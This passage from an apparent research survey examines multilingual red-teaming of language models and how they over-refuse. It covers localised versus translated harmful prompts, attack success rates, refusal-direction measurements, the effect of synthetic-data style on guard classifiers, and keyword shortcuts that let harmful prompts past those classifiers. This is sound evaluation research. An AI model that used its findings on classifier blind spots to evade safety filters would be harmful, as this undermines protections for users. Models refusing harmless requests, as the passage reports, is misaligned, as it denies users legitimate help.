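|---|---|---|
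| Generic filling | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local name, rephrased | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Local name, fixed wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |

The rates for each model are within three points of one another, so neither the local names nor the rephrasing had much effect on how often it gave harmful answers. Olmo's small drop in the 58-language test also disappears when the rephrased prompts are compared with generic versions of the same requests. Apertus-70B, which had by far the largest drop, was not in this test.

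The local and generic versions had similar success rates but often succeeded on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of requests on which both versions succeeded by the number on which at least one did. The overlap was 0.45 for Apertus-8B and 0.40 for Olmo. If each version succeeded on 100 requests, an overlap of 0.45 would mean that both succeeded on 62 of the 138 requests on which at least one did.

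The team concludes that localised prompts expose failures that translation cannot reach, but the overlap alone does not establish this, because two generic fillings of the same template can get different answers. The team found that testing one filling per template misses about half of the templates that at least one filling would break. The failures found with two sets of generic fillings might therefore overlap no more than those found with the generic and local sets, and the paper does not report that comparison. The result does show that testers find more failures when they vary the fillings, whether or not the new ones are local.

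### How people rated MSafeTemp, and what training on it did

The safety experts who disputed many of MSafeTemp's benign labels also rated its prompts from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.43 for natural wording and 4.46 for how well cultural details fitted the setting. Greek prompts scored lowest, with 3.38 and 3.23. The experts commented on literal translations, unfamiliar institutions and scenarios that made no sense.

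These ratings are encouraging for the languages they cover, but 10 of the 11 are European and the other is Chinese. They provide no evidence about the cards for Yoruba or Amharic, and perhaps no speaker of either language has read them. Each rated language had only one or two raters, and Neuwinger and colleagues give no separate average for localised prompts. The team also warns that every prompt keeps the label of its English seed, even though a local extremist group or slur can make a request more serious than the original.

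The team then trained several models on MSafeTemp, first to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and then on comparisons between the models' own better and worse answers. The table shows results for three models that already had some safety training. The maths column shows scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Maths |
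|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, after | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| Apertus-8B, after | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |

Harmful answers fell sharply, including in languages that were not in the training data. All three models also got worse at maths, and Olmo began to refuse a fifth of the harmless requests. The team suspects that the general instruction data it mixed in partly caused the lower maths scores.

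The safety gains are weaker on tests from other sources. The training and test prompts in the table came from different English seeds, but the same method and model produced both. On the Aya red-teaming set, which native speakers wrote, harmful answers were already rare and fell from 2.1% to 0.5% for Olmo and from 0.8% to 0.5% for Llama. On PolyTox, a multilingual toxicity test, the rate fell from 7.0% to 5.7% for Olmo but rose from 4.4% to 6.1% for Llama and from 4.7% to 5.8% for Apertus. The models had less room to improve on these outside tests, but they may also have learned to recognise the style of MSafeTemp's prompts. The main training comparison did not vary the share of localised prompts, so it does not show whether they helped.

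### Separating language from setting

A Korean prompt about Korean institutions differs from its English original in both language and setting. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *ROK-FORTRESS* to measure the two effects separately. Their team, from the American data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, prepared 670 prompts about national security and public safety in four versions, combining English or Korean with an American or a Korean setting. Native Korean speakers translated and adapted the prompts without AI tools, replacing American agencies and places with Korean counterparts. Another 565 prompts contain no local references and have only English and Korean versions.

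Three model judges vote on up to seven yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it gives specific targeting guidance. Each question is weighted from 1 to 3 by the severity of the harm. If a prompt's questions have a total weight of 8 and the judges vote yes on questions worth 4, the answer scores 50 out of 100. A safe refusal scores zero.

These invented averages show how the design works:

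| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 35 |
| Korean | 30 | 27 |

Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 10 in the American setting and by 8 in the Korean one. Switching from the American to the Korean setting lowers it by 5 in English and by 3 in Korean, an average of 4. Language matters slightly less in the Korean setting, and this difference between 10 and 8 is an interaction. A study that compared only the American prompt in English with the Korean prompt in Korean would find a drop of 13 but could not show how much of it came from language and how much from setting.

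In the real results for 14 models, Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on prompts without local references, and the Korean setting lowered it by about 4 points on the other prompts. The effect of setting appeared in all 14 models when the prompts were in English and in 11 when they were in Korean. The comparison using Korean prompts is the closest to the one Choi and colleagues made, but they found the opposite, with adaptation raising the rate in Korean for all four of their models. The interaction between language and setting was statistically reliable for only two models, both Korean, and in both the Korean setting reduced the effect of language.

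The models may have scored lower in Korean because translation spoiled details that made the English prompts effective, not because the models are safer in Korean. Experts had refined the English prompts by testing them repeatedly on mostly American models. To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences and counted how often models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. Five closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points, but five open models complied more, by 6.0 points. The open models' apparent safety advantage in Korean therefore depended on how experts had written the English prompts.

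Extra caution also partly explains why responses were less harmful in Korean. Models refused more harmless requests in Korean than in English, in some cases about twice as many. But for 12 of the 14 models, answers to harmful prompts were less harmful in Korean even when the team left out refusals.

### The refusal direction in four African languages

Attack success rates are hard to measure in languages that models handle badly, because many answers are garbled. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* instead examines what happens inside a model as it processes a prompt. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers made literal versions by correcting Google translations of Do-Not-Answer, an English safety test. They then rewrote these to match how people in their communities speak and what they refer to.

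Each layer of a language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result is the refusal direction, which captures how the numbers shift when an English prompt is harmful. They calculated the same kind of shift within each African language and measured how much of the English one it retained:

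retained share = 100 × (*e* · *t*) / (*e* · *e*)

Here *e* is the English refusal direction, *t* is the shift in the other language, and the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results.

Suppose the lists had only two numbers and *e* was (3, 4), so that *e* · *e* is 9 + 16 = 25. If *t* for literal prompts is (2, −1), then *e* · *t* is 6 − 4 = 2, and the retained share is 8%. If *t* for localised prompts is (2, −1.25), then *e* · *t* is 6 − 5 = 1, and the share is 4%. The cosine similarity between these two shifts is about 0.995, where 1 means identical directions. Literal and localised prompts can therefore have a cosine similarity close to 1 even when one retains twice as much of the English signal as the other. In the study, the similarity between the two kinds of prompt ranged from 0.95 to 0.996.

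The table gives the retained shares at a middle layer of three models, with literal prompts before the slash and localised prompts after it. A negative share means the shift went against the English direction.

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% / −7.6% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −1.6% / −3.7% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% / 27.7% | −7.4% / −7.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
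| Twi | 5.8% / 4.9% | 3.7% / 2.4% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Localised prompts retained less of the English signal than directly translated ones in 10 of the 12 cases, but the difference was never more than about three points. Both kinds were more than 70 points below English, which is 100% by definition, in every case. On this measure, the language of a prompt matters far more than whether its content is local.

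The weaker signal did not reliably lead to fewer refusals. The average probability that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. In Hausa, where localisation weakened the signal in all three models, the probability rose slightly, from 3.57% to 3.95%. These figures exclude refusals worded differently, and garbled output could also lower them. In Amharic, the internal measure may be distorted before safety training has any influence, because models split Amharic words into many small fragments.

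### What could explain the conflict

Models respond differently to local content, as the two Apertus models did on HarmBench, but this cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because they conflict even for the same model. Llama-3.1-8B's average attack success rate rose from 46.2% on translated prompts to 52.9% on adapted ones in the four-language comparison, but fell from 15.8% to 13.1% in MSafeTemp.

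The choice of languages is not a convincing explanation either. Korean, Japanese and Thai appear in both studies, and in MSafeTemp localisation lowered the rates for Llama-70B and Gemma-31B in all three.

The same Llama model's rate on translated prompts was also almost three times as high in the four-language comparison as in MSafeTemp. Differences in language may explain some of that gap, but the seeds and judges also differed. Choi and colleagues drew seeds from six or more collections and counted any violation of a category's policy. Neuwinger and colleagues used direct requests from HarmBench and had a different model decide whether an answer was unsafe. Neither team scored the other's answers, so nobody knows how much of the gap the judges caused.

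A judge that is more accurate on one kind of prompt can also affect the comparison between translation and adaptation. Lee and colleagues tested possible panels of judges against human decisions. The panel that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts, but 0.75 on the fully adapted Korean ones. They chose a different panel that was more consistent across versions, whereas the four-language comparison used only GPT-4.1 as a judge.

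The studies also mean different things by adaptation. CAGE builds a new request from local news and law, while MSafeTemp inserts a local name and ROK-FORTRESS replaces American institutions with Korean ones. Lee and colleagues point out that KSAFE-MM, a Korean benchmark with images, also found higher attack success for local content, using new requests about Korean history and society. New local scenarios may therefore expose weaknesses that changing names does not. This would fit most of the results and is a plausible reason to prefer CAGE's more expensive approach.

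However, new scenarios also bring new wording, which can change the results even without local content. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues found that paraphrased templates succeeded more often than the main translated template with all seven models, by up to 3.7 points. CAGE rewrites prompts more heavily and adds missing elements, so its rewording could have a larger effect. Translationese could also contribute if the directly translated prompts contain more of it. A team could measure the effect of rewriting by translating CAGE's completed English prompts without adding local material. If those translations drew nearly as many harmful answers as the adapted prompts, most of the 9.3-point increase would come from rewriting rather than culture.

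## Patterns that language models leave in generated and paraphrased data

CAGE and MSafeTemp, like many other safety datasets, use language models to write prompts. Teams that do this usually pass the text through several models in turn, and each step can make the prompts more alike. If harmful and harmless prompts go through different steps, a classifier may also learn to separate them by style rather than by harm.

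### How a pipeline narrows the text

A typical pipeline starts with a policy that defines harm. A person or a model turns the policy into a list of topics, a model writes prompts on each topic, and another model paraphrases them. A filter then removes faulty prompts, and people or models label the rest.

The policy and topic list limit what the prompts can cover. Given a broad topic such as violence, a model tends to repeat a few obvious scenarios. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report by Astroware AI on two open guard models, therefore divides its policies into 2,940 narrow subcategories. This makes the prompts more varied, but they still cover only the listed harms.

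The model that writes the prompts has the most visible effect on their style. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts tend to be grammatically uniform and too explicit. A user might type "parking ticket but sign was behind a tree, can i fight it", while a model asked to write such a request might produce "How can I appeal a parking fine if the sign was not clearly visible?" Over thousands of prompts, the same opening and the same complete sentences recur. Generated harmful prompts may also make their purpose explicit, which real users often don't do.

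Paraphrasing changes the words of a generated prompt but may keep its tidy grammar. Models can also miss the requested length. HaloGuard found that they wrote prompts roughly one length band longer than requested, and adjusted its length targets to compensate.

Filters tend to remove unusual text, which can include realistic text. HaloGuard drops a translation of eight or more words if its type-token ratio is below 0.40 or if any pair of neighbouring words occurs at least four times. The team added this rule because weak models fall into repetitive loops in low-resource languages, which happened in over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. But a long, normal Spanish prompt can easily contain "de la" four times, so the rule probably removes some good prompts too.

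Another HaloGuard filter uses a model to check whether harmful prompts kept their intent in translation. In an Amharic pilot it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate, so the team switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Harmless translations did not go through this filter. If the team had left it on, very few harmful Amharic prompts would have remained, and a classifier could have learned that Amharic text is safe.

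Labelling can narrow the data further. A team that keeps only prompts that several models label the same way, as CAGE did with its seeds, loses many borderline cases.

Most pipelines also specify one standard variety of each language. HaloGuard's translators had to write Hindi in Devanagari, not Latin letters, so the data leaves out a common way of typing Hindi. Outputs can still contain unintended text. The HaloGuard team found some in which the model had translated its own instructions instead of the prompt, and others with leftover labels from the instructions. Al Sahili and colleagues found translations that were still in English.

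### Generated and rewritten hate speech

Hate speech researchers began training detectors on generated text before chatbots became common. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) added generated tweets to several hate speech datasets and reported large gains in detection. For some models, scores were still rising after 240,000 generated examples. The generated tweets included hateful words missing from the original data and repeated others that had been rare there. The paper treats this repetition as an advantage because it gives a classifier clearer word statistics. But the repetition also encourages the classifier to rely on individual words, which helps little with sarcasm or implied hatred. The paper acknowledges that detectors have trouble with both.

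Rewriting existing messages should preserve more of their variety than generating new ones. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli (2024), in *Don't Augment, Rewrite?*, trained classifiers on abusive messages that a language model had rewritten. This seemed to make the classifiers more robust on other datasets, possibly because rewriting removes quirks of the original dataset that they would otherwise learn. The rewording must have been thorough, because searching online for the new versions did not turn up the original messages.

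Later results were less consistent. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, found that performance could differ greatly between targeted groups. Simpler ways of adding data sometimes improved classifiers more than advanced language models did.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier collection written by six models, GPT-4's texts were coherent but often formulaic, while those of OPT, an older model, contained unfinished sentences and leftover text from the instructions. A classifier trained on such data may learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether it is hateful.

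To get more variety, Zhang and colleagues used eight models and 2,285 personas, which are short descriptions of imagined speakers. They selected the personas by repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen. The selected personas differed more than a random selection would, with an average distance of 0.415 between each persona and its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.312. They report that the personas made the texts more varied in meaning and vocabulary.

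However, every request asked for a monologue of two or three sentences, so the texts are still similar in length and form. The same template produced both favourable and hostile views of each group, so form alone should not reveal the label. A small detector trained on this data reached an average F1 of 77.5% on four outside benchmarks, most of them written by people, which is better evidence than a high score on text from the same pipeline.

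These studies either trained on individual English texts or did not focus on differences between languages. The closest evidence from another language concerns a milder subject, inclusive language in Italian job advertisements. Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Conversations, Real Results*, generated data for detecting it. In most cases, models trained on this data did better than other models on both real and synthetic tests. The patterns left by the generator evidently did not stop the models from learning something useful about real Italian, although hate speech in a low-resource language would be a much harder test.

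Neuwinger and colleagues' paraphrased templates cover far more languages. But their comparison of success rates shows how chatbots respond to paraphrases, not whether a classifier trained on them learns the paraphraser's style.

### Length and diversity under activation steering

Models with safety training produce few examples of bad behaviour for a detector to learn from. Researchers can generate more with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state to push its writing towards a chosen trait. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested this for toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source document. They used two sizes of the open model OLMo-2, four steering methods and ten steering strengths.

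Compressing a set of responses as a single file gives a measure of their diversity. Repeated phrases take up little space once compressed, so less varied sets have a higher compression ratio, which is the original size divided by the compressed size. For example, 60 kilobytes of varied responses might shrink to 30, a ratio of 2, while 60 kilobytes of similar responses might shrink to 15, a ratio of 4.

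Stronger steering made the responses more alike in seven of the eight combinations of model and trait, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model. Variety within single responses fell much less, so a reviewer who reads responses one at a time could easily miss the problem. Stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's responses but consistently lengthened the larger model's.

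Deshpande and colleagues then trained detectors on datasets in which they had replaced the bad responses with steered ones but kept the original acceptable responses. Traces of steering therefore appeared only in responses labelled "bad". The test responses came from the original datasets and contained no such traces, so a detector that had learned to recognise steering would do poorly.

In the main experiment, 29 of 112 steered datasets produced a better detector than bad responses obtained through prompting did. Of these, 19 were for unfaithfulness and none were for toxicity. In a smaller experiment that steered only one layer of the model, 12 of 24 did better, for a total of 41 of 136, or 30%. For three of the four traits, the best steered dataset beat prompting, but a team that chose its settings at random would usually have done better with prompting.

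Responses that showed the trait more strongly tended to produce worse detectors. Either stronger traces of steering or the loss of coherence could explain this, and the study does not separate the two. A score that combined trait strength, coherence and diversity correlated more consistently with detector quality than one without diversity. But none of these correlations exceeded 0.49 in the main experiment, and each came from only 28 detectors. The detectors judged model responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompts.

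### When the translator depends on the label

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hindi translation pipeline that used different systems for safe and unsafe text. The team chose Llama-3.1-405B as the main translator because human annotators rated its Hindi translations above those of competing models. Since language models often refuse to translate unsafe text, the team first sorted the data with a guard model. Google Cloud Translation handled everything marked unsafe, about 5% of the total, and Llama translated the rest.

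Llama translated whole prompts at once, while Google's system typically works line by line, which can weaken the connections between sentences. A model judge generally preferred Llama's translations. When the team kept only translations with the maximum score, it discarded about 50% of Llama's instruction data and 55% of the version that Google had translated entirely.

Even weak differences in style can add up to a strong clue. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, of which 500 are unsafe. Three unrelated habits of style each appear in 60% of Google's translations and 20% of Llama's. The table shows how many prompts have the first habit, the first two, or all three:

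| Habits present | Unsafe prompts | Other prompts | Share that is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 1,900 | 14% |
| First two | 180 | 380 | 32% |
| All three | 108 | 76 | 59% |

A prompt with all three habits is about 12 times as likely to be unsafe as the average prompt, regardless of its content. A model trained to refuse unsafe requests could become more likely to refuse harmless Hindi prompts in Google's translation style. However, the content of an unsafe request is usually a much stronger clue than its style, so the model may not learn to rely much on the translator's habits.

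Paul and colleagues did not test for this, and their paper contains no safety evaluation. However, they trained a second set of models on Hindi data that Google alone had translated, so the translation style could not reveal the label. One of their tests consists of maths problems that Google translated and people then corrected. On that test, with 100,000 Hindi examples, the model trained on both translators' work scored 40.9% and the Google-only model scored 40.7%. If the first model had learned to refuse text in Google's style, it should have scored lower.

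This is weak evidence, because the corrections may have changed the style and few models would mistake a maths problem for a dangerous request. A better test would be to translate each of a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects with both systems and compare the two models' refusals.

An early version of HaloGuard was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. This does not show that models also learn a translator's habits, because those are much harder to recognise than a script.

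### HaloGuard's style anchors and pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes two ways to prevent such shortcuts during generation. The first is the style anchor, an existing prompt whose length, tone and everyday vocabulary the generator imitates. The anchors come from about 161,000 records, including real conversations and the training portions of public safety datasets. The second is to have a model rewrite some of the generated prompts to sound more human.

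The second is the paired counterfactual, a form of matched pair in which the generator writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one together, using the same anchor. Both are on the same topic and share alarming words where possible. For arson, the harmless prompt might ask how investigators detect accelerants, the substances that make a fire spread faster. If the pipeline later adds unusual formatting or a fictional frame, it adds it to both prompts, so that neither feature reveals the label. The team also keeps each pair together when dividing the data into training and test sets, so the classifier is never tested on the counterpart of a prompt it has already seen.

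In all, 231,231 records belong to a pair. The harmless records in these pairs cover only nine fixed kinds of purpose, such as law, history and journalism, so a classifier could learn the vocabulary of those purposes instead of the alarming words. The training data also contains ordinary harmless prompts on everyday subjects, which should make that shortcut less useful.

The smaller version of HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven English benchmarks, compared with 87.0% for the best competing model, which is almost nine times as large. However, the team did not retrain HaloGuard without anchors or without pairs, so the result does not show that either one works. The competing models also differ from HaloGuard in base model, policy and amount of data.

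HaloGuard's largest leads over the best rival on each test were 7.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.0 on WildGuardTest. Both datasets also supplied anchors, so HaloGuard may have benefited from learning their style. That can't fully explain the results, because HaloGuard also led by 2.7 points on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which is not a listed anchor source, and trailed five of its eight rivals on Aegis, even though Aegis is a listed source.

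### Pairs in 46 languages

The HaloGuard team translated both members of each pair into every language so that script would not correlate with label. The translating model first had to name the tone and register of the English prompt, then preserve them without tidying the text.

The classes still ended up unbalanced. Refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful translations in a language, and the check on intent removed more. Harmful prompts make up 45.4% of the English data but 25.4% to 36.1% of the data in each other language group. Language therefore still predicts the label slightly, but now non-English text is more likely to be harmless than English text.

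The table compares these shares with how often the smaller HaloGuard model flagged harmless prompts as unsafe:

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% |

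*HaloGuard 1.0* compares the other languages with a rate of 4.3% for English, but that figure comes from separate English benchmarks. In the table, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts have almost the same rate as English ones. Therefore, a non-Latin script alone no longer seems to make the classifier more likely to flag a prompt. The report gives no comparable rates for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

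The Indic and Southeast Asian figures probably describe only Hindi and Thai. Weighting each group's figure by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, PolyGuard's 17-language test set, gives exactly the 23.9% overall average that HaloGuard reports. Hindi is the only Indic language in that set, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

The HaloGuard team attributes these two high rates mainly to a lack of harmful training examples, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest harmful shares. In the table, however, three other groups have smaller shares and much lower rates. Fewer harmful examples would also normally make a classifier less likely to flag a prompt. The translator does not obviously explain the problem either, because the model that translated the Indic data also translated the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data. Enlarging HaloGuard to 4 billion parameters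 lowered the rates only to 60.7% and 52.6%.

### Harmless data in Constitutional Classifiers

HaloGuard adapts a method from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic. The method uses a "constitution", which consists of written lists of harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmless list includes high-school chemistry and household chemicals. A model that has not been trained to refuse writes queries and answers for both lists, and another model filters out any refusals that still occur. The Anthropic team then expands the data by translating, paraphrasing and otherwise altering it, and adds harmless text collected separately.

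Because the same model writes examples for both lists, its style should not distinguish the classes. If the team had used only the separate pools as harmless data, all the generated text would have been harmful, and the classifier could have learned to recognise generated text.

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without generated harmless data, keeping the other harmless text the same. Including the generated data improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. This fits the idea that without this data, the classifier learns the generator's style. But the generated data also covers harmless chemistry, which helps the classifier learn the policy's boundary.

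A second experiment supports the content explanation. The team divided the generated harmless data into harmless chemistry, other harmless subjects, and harms unrelated to chemistry, which this classifier was supposed to let through. Leaving out any one of the three made the classifiers worse, even though plenty of generated harmless text remained. So subject coverage matters in itself, but the first experiment does not show how much style adds. Neither experiment varied the pool of other harmless text, so its effect is also unknown.

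Harmless examples can also be too similar to harmful ones. The team tried adding harmless queries from its automated red-teaming system, but found that these queries resembled the prohibited categories so closely that they added noise to the training data. Closely matched pairs like HaloGuard's carry the same risk if the generator does not fully remove the harmful intent.

Using more kinds of augmentation generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. That experiment combined translation and paraphrase with other changes, so it does not show what either contributes on its own.

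The finished system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it refused only 0.38 percentage points more often than that model, which is good evidence that the classifiers did not simply learn to flag anything unlike their training text. They were less reliable on specialised subjects, wrongly flagging 26% of very difficult chemistry questions but only 1.5% of easier ones. The refusal rate also combines all languages, so it could hide a problem like HaloGuard's in Hindi if few of the conversations were in the affected language.

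## Classifiers that learned wording and style instead of harm

The early HaloGuard classifier that treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger had learned a shortcut, a rule that works on text like its training data and fails on other text. Researchers have found many such shortcuts in safety classifiers, mostly in English, using methods first developed for other language tasks.

In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task behind XNLI, but showed it only the second sentence of each pair. This partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives only part of each example, still labeled about 67% of pairs correctly in a widely used dataset, where guessing would get about 33%. Crowd workers had written the second sentences to fit assigned labels, and words such as "nobody" were common in their contradictions. Such a result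 shows that part of the input is enough to predict many of the labels, but a model trained on whole pairs might still rely on other evidence.

A year later Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers can also learn to penalise a dialect. Hate speech detectors were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. They had learned this bias from their training data, in which human annotators had labelled such tweets offensive more often.

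### Keywords and questions in guard models

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for similar patterns in the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model. Much of that data comes from language models, and its safe prompts tend to be questions while its harmful ones tend to be commands. To find the words most closely tied to each label, the team used a measure called local mutual information:

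LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log(*p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*))

Here *p*(*w*, *y*) is how often word *w* and label *y* occur together, *p*(*y* | *w*) is how often the label is *y* when the word is present, and *p*(*y*) is how common the label is overall. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset are safe. If "how" appears in 10% of prompts, and 90% of those are safe, its score for the safe label is 0.09 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.053. A word that appears in 0.1% of prompts, all of them safe, scores 0.001 × log(1/0.5), or about 0.0007. The measure therefore favours common words, which a classifier has more chances to learn. In WildGuard's data, the top five terms for the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can".

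The team then made lists of 1 to 100 words, chosen at random from the 100 words most associated with harm. These lists contained no request, so the team counted them as safe. As the lists grew longer, WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally flagged more of them. This did not happen with lists of random words, which shows that the lack of grammar did not trigger the flags. Lists of alarming words are unusual inputs, and flagging them would do little damage in practice. Words associated with safe prompts had the opposite effect and led NemoGuard to accept up to 135 of 683 harmful prompts, and WildGuard up to 20.

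Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's results on six test sets with the vocabulary of each set. In the safe prompts of WildGuard's training data, 33.0% of the words are safe-associated and 16.5% are harm-associated.

| Test set | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Harm-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
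| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |

Precision was highest on XSTest, whose safe prompts most resemble those in the training data. The team treats this as evidence of keyword bias, but precision also depends on the share of a test's prompts that are harmful. A guard model that catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones has a precision of 95% if half the prompts are harmful, and 58% if 7% are. Some of the differences in the table would therefore appear even if WildGuard ignored keywords.

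The harmful prompts in XSTest provide a better test. Safe-associated words make up 36.2% of their text and harm-associated words only 13.5%, so a pure keyword detector would miss most of them. WildGuard caught 91.5%, so it must use other information too, although keywords clearly influence it.

### Single words that change a refusal

A chat model is also a kind of classifier when it decides whether to refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) measured how much a single English word affects that decision in eight open models. Adding an unrelated alarming word to harmful prompts raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

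The models may have refused because they interpreted the extra word as part of the request, rather than because they had learned a shortcut. When the team added the ten most alarming words to harmless prompts, refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words, and in 98.6% of the refusals the models treated the word as something the user had asked about.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the meaning the same. The team took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that had not contributed to the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

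The synonym result matters for translation because translators constantly choose between synonyms. If the effect is similar in other languages, two accurate translations of the same harmless prompt could get noticeably different refusal rates. The difference would also depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by their effect on an internal signal linked to refusal, and one Qwen model's ranking correlated with those of the other seven models at between 0.36 and 0.76.

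### Overt wording in AdvBench and HarmBench

Because models react to particular words, a safety score depends partly on how often those words occur in the test. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) extracted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases from the combined text of AdvBench and HarmBench, two English collections that many later benchmarks reuse. Many were openly incriminating, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely state their intentions so plainly.

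Frequency lists show which phrases are common but not how many prompts contain at least one of them. The team also removed words such as "write" and "create" before counting, so the lists cannot show how many prompts are commands.

The team measured repetition more exactly, using embeddings to score the similarity of every pair of prompts on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts had no near-duplicate, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K's maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 84% unique prompts compared with 96.5% in its own GSM8K sample. Removing near-duplicates at a stricter threshold of 0.9 left 207 AdvBench prompts and all 200 of the HarmBench prompts the team had tested.

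Translating AdvBench into another language would copy this repetition, so a test with 520 translated prompts would contain only about 207 distinct requests. A translation system may also render a recurring phrase the same way each time, which would preserve the cue in the new language. In Golchin and Wetter's tests, models gave harmful answers much more often when requests lacked overt cues.

### Profanity in hate speech detection

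Swearing is another cue that often accompanies harm but is not harmful in itself. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues tested whether language models confuse swearing with hate speech. They took sentences from HateCheck, an English test suite, and changed only the profanity. Hiding the swear word in harmless sentences removed most of the false alarms. Adding one to harmless sentences that had none caused large drops in accuracy, and the drops were generally bigger for larger models.

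Hiding profanity in hateful sentences made the models miss more of them. This result is harder to interpret because, as the team notes, the hidden word was sometimes what made the sentence hateful. Llama Guard 3, the only specialised guard model in the test, changed less in accuracy than the general models did.

The team also tested the models on REACT, a collection of posts in Russian, Ukrainian and Afrikaans labeled separately for hatred and profanity. These are the average accuracies over five combinations of language and target group, with no examples or added reasoning in the instructions. The last row shows how often pairs of human annotators agreed.

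| | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64% | 80% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 90% | 97% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 97% | 83% |
| Human agreement | 92% | 95% | 96% | 86% |

All five models recognised hate speech less often when it contained no profanity, by 16 to 24 points, but human agreement was only 3 points lower. People evidently could still recognise hate speech without profanity, even though it may be subtler.

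The false alarms are weaker evidence. Human agreement was also 10 points lower on harmless posts that contained profanity, and two of the five models lost no more accuracy than that. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen 3 14B had the largest drops, at 20 points each. Llama Guard 3 had good results in English, but the English and non-English posts come from different collections, so language may not explain the difference. Some of the REACT groups are also very small. The Afrikaans scores for harmless posts with profanity are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests there were only 14 such posts.

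### Probes that flag harmless prompts

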